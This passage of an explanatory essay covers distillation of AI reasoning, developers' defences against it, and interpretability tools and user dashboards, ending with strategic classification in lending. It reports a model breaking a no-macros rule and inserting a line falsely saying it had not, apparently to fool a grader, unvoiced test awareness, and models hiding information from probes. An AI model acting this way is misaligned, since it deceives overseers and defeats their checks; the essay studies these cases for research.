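The other safety argument concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique is ordinary. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image model into smaller versions and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation. The dispute is about companies that distill a model without its developer's consent, which the industry calls adversarial distillation.

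Reasoning is especially useful for training a student model because it includes the steps that led to an answer, while a final answer such as "32 weeks" gives the student only one thing to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, identifies chains of thought as a prime target and warns that copiers may replicate a model's core abilities without the corresponding safety measures. A student that learns from thousands of solved coding problems may become good at coding but see very few examples of the teacher model refusing a dangerous request. It also doesn't inherit any filters that the teacher's developer runs outside the model.

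Developers say this problem already exists. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) added that companies have released distilled models without proportionate safeguards.

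Hiding a model's full reasoning helps only if a student model learns less from summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes an experiment that tested this. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a model of GPT-6 Astra's class first carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that users would see and another on the exact reasoning. It then gave both copies a small amount of reinforcement learning and ran them on two cybersecurity tests. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

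| Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for students with the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count. At a budget of about 16,000, the order on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning, and the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% while the other scored 13.6%. The other student may have learned to reason at length and run out of tokens, but this is only a guess.

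With a large budget, the student learned clearly more from the exact reasoning than from summaries, but further training mattered at least as much. On both tests, a student trained only on summaries and then with reinforcement learning did better than one trained on the exact reasoning without reinforcement learning. Hiding the original reasoning therefore makes copying less effective, but someone who can train the student further can make up much of the difference.

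Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. OpenAI's results don't entirely support this, because the student trained on exact reasoning was still about 8 to 10 points ahead at the end.

Anthropic found a gap of similar size, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

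All these tests measure ability, so they support only part of the safety argument. The argument also requires that the copied model lack safeguards, which depends largely on what its developer does after copying. A company could distil a model and then add good safeguards, or it could build an equally dangerous model without copying anyone and add no safeguards.

### How developers protect the reasoning, and who pays

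OpenAI and Anthropic now use classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to block attempts to obtain hidden reasoning. They also close accounts they judge to be distilling their models. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

The defences seem to have improved quickly. In OpenAI's internal tests, simulated attempts to obtain the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates that distillers now harvest about 90 to 99% less data from Claude. OpenAI's figure depends on how closely its simulated attackers resemble real ones, and Anthropic's presumably leaves out undetected harvesting.

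Hiding the reasoning also causes problems for honest customers. Programs that run long tasks often shorten or edit the earlier part of a conversation to save space. If they do this with OpenAI's newest models, the system discards the reasoning that came after the edited part. The model may then have to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to the conversation instead of rewriting it, and offers its own tool for compressing long conversations.

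Anthropic has introduced a related restriction, called preserved thinking, which stops customers from editing the conversation history. According to Anthropic, it covers every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but on several older models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Some developers have had to change their software as a result. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block under 0.1% of requests, and it charges for blocked requests. Even at that low rate, a customer who sends a million requests could have hundreds of legitimate ones blocked and still pay for them. OpenAI's document gives no rate for wrongly blocked requests.

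Snyk reports that researchers extracted hidden reasoning from commercial models and that it contained private data. A customer who never sees the reasoning can't check it for passwords or patients' names.

### Safety and commercial motives

OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding its models' reasoning in 2024, two years before it published its safety case against distillation. Willison took the phrase to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on reasoning that it had paid to develop. Anthropic similarly complains that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. That is a legitimate business concern, but it doesn't depend on whether the copied models are safe.

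It is hard to tell from what companies have given up whether they want to protect safety or their lead. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business, which amounted to trillions of tokens. Anthropic points out that distillers are paying customers, so doing nothing would have been easier. This is some evidence that it cares about safety. But a company that wanted only to protect its lead might also turn distillers away, because a cheap copy of its best model could cost it much more later.

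OpenAI's usage policies suggest that safety is not its only aim. The revised policies, which took effect on 20 November 2026, the day it published its document on distillation, forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to build a substitute for OpenAI's AI, whether by creating training data, grading answers or selecting examples. The ban applies to a competitor with better safeguards than OpenAI's as much as to one with none. If safety were the only aim, OpenAI could hide the reasoning just for dangerous subjects, or allow distillation by companies that agreed to meet a safety standard. It has little reason to look for the narrowest restriction that would be safe if it benefits commercially from a broad one.

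It's also unclear how much extra danger distillation creates. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask this before they lock in new restrictions on AI models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can produce a huge improvement in an area where a company doesn't have its own training process, but that most distillation is a fairly benign way to process and refine existing data.

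If a company would have reached a dangerous level of ability within a few months anyway, hiding the reasoning delays it by only those months. The delay could still be valuable, for example if software makers use it to fix flaws before more attackers can exploit them. But deciding whether the delay justifies what users lose requires an estimate of its length, which a comparison of two students' test scores doesn't provide.

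### The case for showing it

Some of the strongest objections to hiding reasoning come from people who build software on these models. Willison complained in 2024 that OpenAI billed customers for reasoning tokens they couldn't see, and called the loss of visibility a big step backwards. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens of reasoning for the prompts that needed it most, many times the length of a typical answer. Customers can't tell whether the model used those tokens to make progress on the problem or just repeated itself.

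Customers need to see a model's reasoning to catch its errors, which is a better argument for showing it than the fact that they pay for the model. Payment alone doesn't create a right to see everything, since people pay lawyers without expecting to read every note. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, grants that a chain of thought isn't always reliable but argues that it's often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. If customers can't read it, a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices, and they may have to deal with deleted files when they could have stopped the agent beforehand.

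O'Shei offers no measurements, but OpenAI's own experiments with monitors support the point. If OpenAI's overseers need the reasoning text, it should also help a company monitor an OpenAI agent that has access to the company's database.

A summary is a poor substitute for the model's full reasoning because the customer can't compare the two. If the chatbot got the patient's dates wrong, she could spot the mistake in the original text. In a summary, she might read only that the model had considered the stage of her pregnancy, which would be true but would omit the dates she could have corrected. Information can be lost when the model doesn't write down an influence on its answer, and again when the summariser shortens what the model did write.

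Some users would still benefit little from the full text. It can be very long, and Park and colleagues found that most readers miss omissions. A patient with one question might get more from a summary that had to state every assumption about her, such as her age and how many weeks pregnant she is. The developer could train the summariser to do this without changing the reasoning. Businesses that run agents for hours have much more at stake, and they can have another model read the full text for them.

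Developers could instead monitor the hidden reasoning on their customers' behalf and warn them when something looks wrong. This would protect the reasoning from copying, and developers may be better than customers at interpreting it. But a customer would then depend on the developer to run the monitor, to look for the problems that matter to that customer, and to report embarrassing findings about its own product. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, wasn't running during the Hugging Face incident.

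## Can a model's internals be read, and can users make use of the readings?

A chain of thought can leave out whatever determined the answer, and the leading companies mostly hide their models' chains of thought. Activations might be a better source, because a model has to compute them to produce an answer. But they are long lists of numbers, and someone has to work out what they represent. Researchers can now do this well enough to discover information missing from a model's written output, though their readings also contain many mistakes. Few of their tools are meant for ordinary chatbot users.

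### Probes

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a formula that estimates from an activation whether some property holds:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. To get w · h, the program multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, and a probe for whether the user is pregnant had w = (2, −1) and b = −1. In one conversation the activation is (1.5, 0.5). The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe gives a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, that the user is pregnant. In another conversation the activation is (0.2, 0.9), the total is −1.5, and the probability is about 0.18.

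To find w and b, researchers collect conversations in which they know whether the user is pregnant, record the activations, and adjust the formula until its output is close to 1 for pregnant users and 0 for everyone else. If the probe is also right about new conversations, the activations contain the information. But the model might not use it, or the probe might have learned to detect something that tends to go with pregnancy, such as talk of midwives.

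To find out whether a reading is causal, researchers change the activation and see what the model does. Adding 0.6 × w, which is (1.2, −0.6), to the second activation gives (1.4, 0.3), and the probe's output rises to 0.82. The researchers chose the change to raise that output, so the evidence has to come from the model's next answer. If the model now warns against a painkiller that is unsafe in pregnancy, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the direction w affects its answers.

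In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. They trained probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on conversations in which language models played the users. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were 94 to 98% accurate. The researchers then used the probes to push the chatbot's activations towards contrasting groups, such as adolescents and older adults, and had GPT-4 match the two resulting answers to the groups. With these probes, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly on 80 to 93% of questions, depending on the trait; chance was 50%. With another set of probes, trained at a different point in the conversation, it did so on 93 to 100%, although those probes were slightly less accurate at predicting the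 traits. So the direction that best predicts a trait isn't always the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe answers only the question that its maker thought of. A sparse autoencoder can find things nobody asked about, because it rewrites the whole activation as a sum of a few learned directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learned in training, and each f is the strength of that direction in this activation. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ), where ĥ is the sum on the right-hand side above and no strength can be negative. The first term keeps the sum close to h, and the second pushes nearly all the strengths to zero by penalising their total. Without the second term, the sum could mix thousands of directions, too many for anyone to read.

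Researchers need this step because models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. The learned directions are easier to interpret. Researchers call them features, though in feature attribution that word means the inputs. They label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. For the pregnant patient's message, the sum might be 0.9 × "pregnancy" + 0.6 × "headache" plus a few weaker terms.

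The label is a guess based on correlation. To test it causally, much as they would a probe, researchers set the feature to zero in the running model, or replace it with another, and check whether the answer changes as they would expect if the label were right.

### Circuit tracing

Knowing which features are active doesn't explain how the model got from the question to the answer. Circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, follows how features act on one another:

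1. The researchers build a copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons.
2. They run a prompt through the copy and add a correction wherever its numbers differ from the original's. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but they show how much the copy misses.
3. They calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered the later features and the answer.
4. They delete whatever hardly mattered and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.
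5. They return to the original model, suppress or swap some of the features, and check whether the diagram predicted the effects.

The last step is a causal test on the original model. The diagram describes the copy, so without this test it is only a hypothesis about the original. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the original model answered Sacramento.

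The researchers also tested the preeclampsia case by suppressing the model's preeclampsia features. The model's most likely follow-up question then changed from one about disturbed vision to one about reduced appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders. Features for those disorders had been active from the start, as an alternative diagnosis. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features led the model to its original question.

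These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In their best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers ending in 6 and 9. Some of its features estimated that the answer was near 92, while others computed in parallel, from the final digits, that it must end in 5. Together these gave 95. This differs from the method most people learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

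The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer, and it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They also traced this exchange and found the same features active as before.

The features for adding 6 and 9 also appeared in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal came out. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for adding 9 and 9, the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998. This strongly suggests that the features are part of the calculation and don't merely accompany it.

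The model probably wasn't hiding anything. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic through a different process that gave it no insight into its own method. Its explanation described a correct way to add 36 and 59 that the model hadn't used, and a user had no way to tell. One sum by a 2024 model doesn't show how common such false explanations are. A model that writes out its working before it answers might really use the carried 1 it writes down.

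### Turning activations into sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in ordinary language. They mostly studied Anthropic's own models, and started with two copies of the model they wanted to read. One copy receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close, so its descriptions have to carry information about the activation.

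The researchers measured success as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. A high score alone doesn't prove that the descriptions mean what they seem to, because the two copies might have developed a private code. But the score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French.

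Some readings led to discoveries that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The readings suggested that the model had inferred, long before answering, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

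In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of coding shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it hadn't. It didn't discuss this in its written output, but the descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

The method also gives some idea of how often a model's internals show signs of test awareness that are missing from its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each Opus 4.6 response and flagged the response if any description mentioned being tested. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model's responses never raised the possibility of a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations (4%), both of which were about designing tests. The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations but don't measure the strength of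 the model's beliefs. In a test of whether the model would commit blackmail, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model's responses did.

The descriptions are much less reliable on details than on general themes. They make false claims about the text that the model has just read at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "a substantial rate", and further training barely changes that rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recur at neighbouring words are more reliable than those that don't. Both patterns come from checking claims about the text, and the most important claims, those about what the model believes, can't be checked in the same way.

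In a causal test, the researchers edited a description of a half-finished poem so that it pointed to a mouse instead of a rabbit. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

Activation oracles are models that answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the model it came from is hiding something. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that they match or beat the best earlier methods on auditing tests. But a question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted the scores of their own oracles by up to 10%, and that the oracles confidently invented explanations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that an oracle can fail to report a concept that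 is present in the activation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found cases in which the oracle's stated confidence didn't reflect its internal uncertainty.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic presented in July 2026, produces a ranked list of words instead of sentences. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would alter the model's present and later output, then average the results over a thousand prompts. Applying this average to a new activation gives the words the model is most disposed to write at some point. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared during safety tests. Removing the matching representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise not shown. This is stronger evidence than a description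 alone, because it shows that the model's suspicion that the tests were staged had been affecting its conduct. The lens mostly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is noise.

Readings of internals are therefore good leads for an investigator who can check them in other ways, but they aren't yet good enough to certify a model. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues complain that the field has no standard way to audit its experiments. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that each was partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare their results.

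### A dashboard for users

Sentences are easier to read than activations, but generating about 500 tokens of description for every word the model reads would take a lot of time and computing power. Probes need almost no computing power, and Chen and colleagues used theirs to build a display for ordinary users. It appeared next to the chat window and showed what the chatbot had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for its confidence. Users could also fix a trait at a chosen value and have the chatbot answer again.

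The researchers tried this with 19 people. Each asked the chatbot for an outfit for a friend's party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. Participants did one task with a plain chat window, one with the display, and one with the display and its controls. They thought aloud as they worked, filled in questionnaires and gave a short interview at the end.

After six turns of conversation, the chatbot's inferences about users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). These figures measure how accurately the chatbot judged its users, but transparency requires the display to show accurately what the chatbot inferred. The chatbot took one man for a woman, and seeing this mistake on the display was useful because it explained why the chatbot was recommending dresses.

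Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days after he set his status to low. Three people got more detailed answers with their gender set to male than to female. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed that no direct flights existed after they set the user's status to low. Another finding would give a pregnant patient good reason to worry: one participant got much shorter answers when he changed his education or status.

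These controls work like a counterfactual explanation, except that the user changes an inference inside the model instead of a fact in the input. They also meet Fok and Weld's test better than most explanations do, because people know their own age and gender and can quickly check the display.

Participants were more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot. Their trust rose when the inferences were correct and often fell when they discovered stereotypes, which seems reasonable. Five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy, though some preferred to know about the inferences rather than have them made invisibly. The study was small, most participants had a background in science or technology, and it didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

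### What came after the dashboard

Later projects have displayed the chatbot's own traits. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 people write instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. A comparison group saw no readings, and the others saw a circular chart of traits such as empathy and sycophancy, calculated from the model's activations before the conversation began. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits when they predicted them unaided. The chart didn't change how they revised their instructions, but it did make them trust the chatbot more.

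This combination is worrying because some of the readings were poor. The researchers compared each reading with the trait level requested in test instructions. The requested level accounted for 73 to 90% of the variation in readings of traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for the tendency to make things up. A user could easily have taken a low reading on that trait as a reason to believe the chatbot's factual claims.

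The same team improved the readings for a 2026 study of 246 people, using a larger model and only six traits. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* tested a chart that updated after every message and highlighted the biggest shift. People who saw a chart judged the chatbot's traits about 0.36 standard deviations more accurately than those who saw none, and the updating chart worked better than a fixed one. The charts also reduced people's overconfidence in their ability to predict the chatbot.

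However, the study defined accuracy as agreement with the same internal scores that the charts displayed, so someone who remembered the chart could do well without understanding the chatbot any better. The scores were also least responsive to sycophancy, where the patient most needs them. When the researchers simulated messages designed to make the ordinary assistant more sycophantic, its sycophancy score rose by only 0.06, while messages designed to make it more empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66.

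Other prototypes let people change a model's internal computations. *PatchLens* (2026) is a browser tool that lets non-experts see and alter what a model computes at each layer. In a study of 61 people, its users reported less mental effort than users of a popular teaching tool, and they had more trouble with the interface than with the ideas. *DimSteer* (2026) gives writers sliders that change a draft's style by adjusting the model's activations. In a study, 16 people compared it with ordinary prompting.

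None of these successors is a commercial product. The nearest equivalent is Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes the site's collaboration with Anthropic, which lets anyone get written descriptions of activations from several open-weight models. The site suits curious people better than patients. A company that runs its own chatbot could offer a dashboard cheaply, but it might show customers stereotypes they would otherwise never notice.

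### What happens if developers train on the readings

A developer who can detect an unwanted inference will be tempted to train it away. Suppose the developer of the two-number model penalised it whenever the pregnancy probe gave a high value. Training would have to lower 2h₁ − h₂ − 1. The model might stop inferring pregnancy, or it might move the information into a third number that the probe doesn't use. In the second case, the model would still treat the user as pregnant, but the dashboard would no longer show this.

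This is the same danger as with penalised reasoning, though the evidence for activations is less direct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a related problem in early experiments with their description-writing system. Without preliminary training on readable summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. They think enough further optimisation would probably push even their final system towards a hidden code. The problem lay in the system that reads the model, but it shows that a description can score well without being readable.

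*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more hopeful result, from training a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal readings. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement, so they contributed to it. But the training rewarded what the model wrote when interrupted, not the readings, so it doesn't show that training on the readings is safe. Developers would be wise to keep at least some of their probes out of training, and this matters more as written reasoning becomes less informative.

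### Open weights

Every user study described here relied on an open-weight model, because outsiders can't read a closed model's activations. Open weights are therefore a form of transparency, although they help most users only indirectly, through researchers. Chen and colleagues didn't need Meta's permission to show that its chatbot adjusted its answers to a user's apparent wealth. Tripathy and Buckmann found racial differences inside Google's Gemma 3 even though its decisions looked fair. By contrast, outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic's reports of what it finds inside Claude.

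Open weights still leave much undisclosed, including the training data. They also make it easier to remove a model's safeguards, and a developer can't recall the weights after releasing them. Developers could instead let selected auditors examine the internals of a closed model. This would avoid much of the risk but exclude most of the people who have made such discoveries so far.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

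Some people worry that research into how models work can help others build more powerful ones, perhaps before anyone knows how to make them safe. Hobbhahn and Chan discuss this in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how models compute their answers). They conclude that there is no general answer, and that whether to publish depends mainly on how much a particular finding helps with safety compared with how much it helps to build stronger models.

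Some examples support the worry that interpretability findings could speed up progress in capabilities. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts credits close study of attention, the part of a model that moves information between words, with numerous fundamental improvements. Potts is defending interpretability against people who think it is useless, but the same evidence supports the worry. Another example is H3, a design for language models that drew on interpretability research and helped to prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's discussion.

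The replies mostly question how large the effect is. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, which examines H3, doubts that it should change anyone's mind much in either direction. Another participant notes that almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks eventually lose to simpler methods with more computing power, with a few exceptions such as attention. A commenter replying to Hobbhahn and Chan accepts that researchers should perhaps hold back a finding if they strongly suspect that it would make models more capable, but says this is true of any research and sees no special reason to be cautious about interpretability.

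This reply seems right about most of the work described here. A probe that detects a user's inferred gender is unlikely to help anyone build a stronger model. Techniques that reveal how to train models more efficiently could, and some supporters of interpretability would share those only within a trusted network. Such secrecy would hurt university researchers more than large developers, which have their own interpretability teams and would keep their own results. University researchers would lose methods they need to check those developers' claims. Publication also matters for accuracy. A third group could resolve the disagreement between the papers that Lan and colleagues describe only because both sides had published.

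## Does openness help people game or attack a system?

Publishing how a system works also informs people who want to game or attack it. A loan applicant who knows the bank's rule can tailor his application to it, and an attacker who knows how a company protects its model can look for a way around the protection. Decision-makers often cite these risks as a reason for secrecy, especially in credit scoring.

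### Choosing a rule that people will respond to

*Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), starts from the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed, but only until parents find out, because they can fairly cheaply buy books that nobody reads. Doing so would be gaming, which means changing an input to get a better decision without changing what the decision is meant to measure.

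Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to change their inputs, knowing both the rule and the cost of each change. A person with inputs x chooses the inputs y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so nobody will make a change that costs more than 2. The decision-maker chooses the rule to classify people correctly by their original inputs, taking into account how they will respond to it.

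Suppose applicants with a true score of at least 10 will repay a loan. Anyone can raise their visible score at a cost of 1 per point without becoming more likely to repay, and everyone values the loan at 2. Assume people who would just break even still raise their score.

| True score | Published cutoff of 10 | Published cutoff of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Refused | Refused |
| 8 to just under 10 | Pays up to 2, approved by mistake | Refused |
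| 10 to just under 12 | Approved at no cost | Pays up to 2, approved |
| 12 or more | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

With a cutoff of 10, everyone with a score of 8 or higher gets a loan. With a cutoff of 12, exactly the right people get one, even though the rule is public. But good applicants with scores between 10 and 12 now have to spend something to reach the cutoff, and someone who starts at exactly 10 has to spend as much as the loan is worth to them.

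In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a decision-maker can't be more accurate than under the naive rule (here the cutoff of 10) without increasing this burden. The bank could compromise on a cutoff of 11. It would then wrongly approve people with scores between 9 and 10, but no qualified applicant would have to bear a cost of more than 1.

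The burden can also fall unevenly. Some applicants might be able to raise their scores by only one point, perhaps because they have less money or time. With a cutoff of 12, the bank would refuse those who started between 10 and 11, although they would have repaid. Milli and colleagues show that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups can widen as the institution becomes more accurate.

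The bank also has to know roughly what it costs people to game its rule. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost, but proved that finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable for costs in general. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of its cost was partly wrong.

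### Gaming or real improvement?

In the example, raising the score doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay. Real applicants can sometimes make changes that improve their chances of repaying. Paying off an expensive debt probably makes someone a safer borrower, while opening an extra credit card to look experienced probably doesn't.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. In their example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company has encouraged improvement. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions are gaming. Applicants behave the same way in both cases, and the company can't tell which it is from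 the correlation between contributions and skill.

A rule encourages improvement, on their definition, if the average true outcome is higher after people respond to it than before. It can do so even when it uses a feature that doesn't cause the outcome. A test score doesn't cause skill, but if learning the material is easier than cheating, a published test will still make people more skilled. A bank that gives counterfactual explanations therefore needs to know how applicants are likely to make the change it names, as well as whether that would get them the loan.

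It is difficult to design rules that encourage people to improve rather than game the system. Miller and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which. They cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality, which sounds sensible, didn't make them more productive.

Publishing a rule can help a decision-maker learn which features affect the outcome. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who doesn't know this at first and learns it from people's responses. If applicants pay off their debts because the bank rewards it, and then default less often, the bank has evidence that debt affects default. It could not have learned this from applicants who didn't know the rule.

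### When people have to guess the rule

In the loan example, the ideal would be a secret cutoff of 10 that nobody responds to. The right people would get loans and nobody would pay anything extra. But as soon as people work out the cutoff, everyone from 8 up will pass. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. In Germany, a campaign collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score.

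A cautious bank might use a cutoff of 12, in case people find out, and also keep it secret. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show how this can go wrong. They define the price of opacity as the bank's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The bank's rule is f in both terms, and f̂ is the rule that applicants think it uses.

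Suppose they all think the cutoff is 11.5. Those with scores from 9.5 to 11.5 pay to reach 11.5, those between 11.5 and 12 do nothing, and the bank refuses them all. Because of this half-point mistake, the bank loses every good customer between 10 and 12, and many of those customers waste their money. If they had all guessed 12.5 instead, the bank would have lost only the customers between 10 and 10.5. The rest would have got their loans, though some would have paid more than they needed to.

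Ghalme and colleagues also simulated this with about 20,000 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Each simulated applicant guessed the rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small and by about 4 when each applicant had 4,096 examples. With small samples, the lender wrongly refused about half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under an open rule.

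People with few contacts suffered most because they had the least to learn from. One simulated applicant would have got a loan on her real figures. But nearly all her contacts had been refused loans, so she misjudged the rule, changed her figures and was refused.

These results assume that the bank designs its rule for applicants who know it, then keeps the rule secret. If the bank could predict applicants' guesses, it could choose a rule to suit them, but secrecy makes those guesses harder to predict. The price of opacity can also be negative. If the secret cutoff is 10 and all applicants think it is 9, those who try to game the rule fall short and the bank makes no mistakes. So secrecy can protect a bank that hasn't prepared for gaming, as long as applicants keep guessing too low.

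People often know an old rule but not the current one, as when universities publish last year's admission cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, with each rule counting γ times as much as the next. They prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), or roughly ten when γ = 0.9. This is a worst case, in which applicants arrive in the order that causes the most mistakes. But it shows why secrecy can hurt someone who is still adjusting a rule, because applicants keep responding to rules the decision-maker has abandoned.

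Partial disclosure is also possible. The bank could truthfully announce that the cutoff is between 10 and 12, and privately use 10. Cautious applicants would aim for 12, which is too expensive for anyone below 10. Qualified applicants who couldn't afford to raise their scores would still get loans, which they wouldn't under a real cutoff of 12. But the bank couldn't do this for long, because people would eventually notice that 10 was enough.

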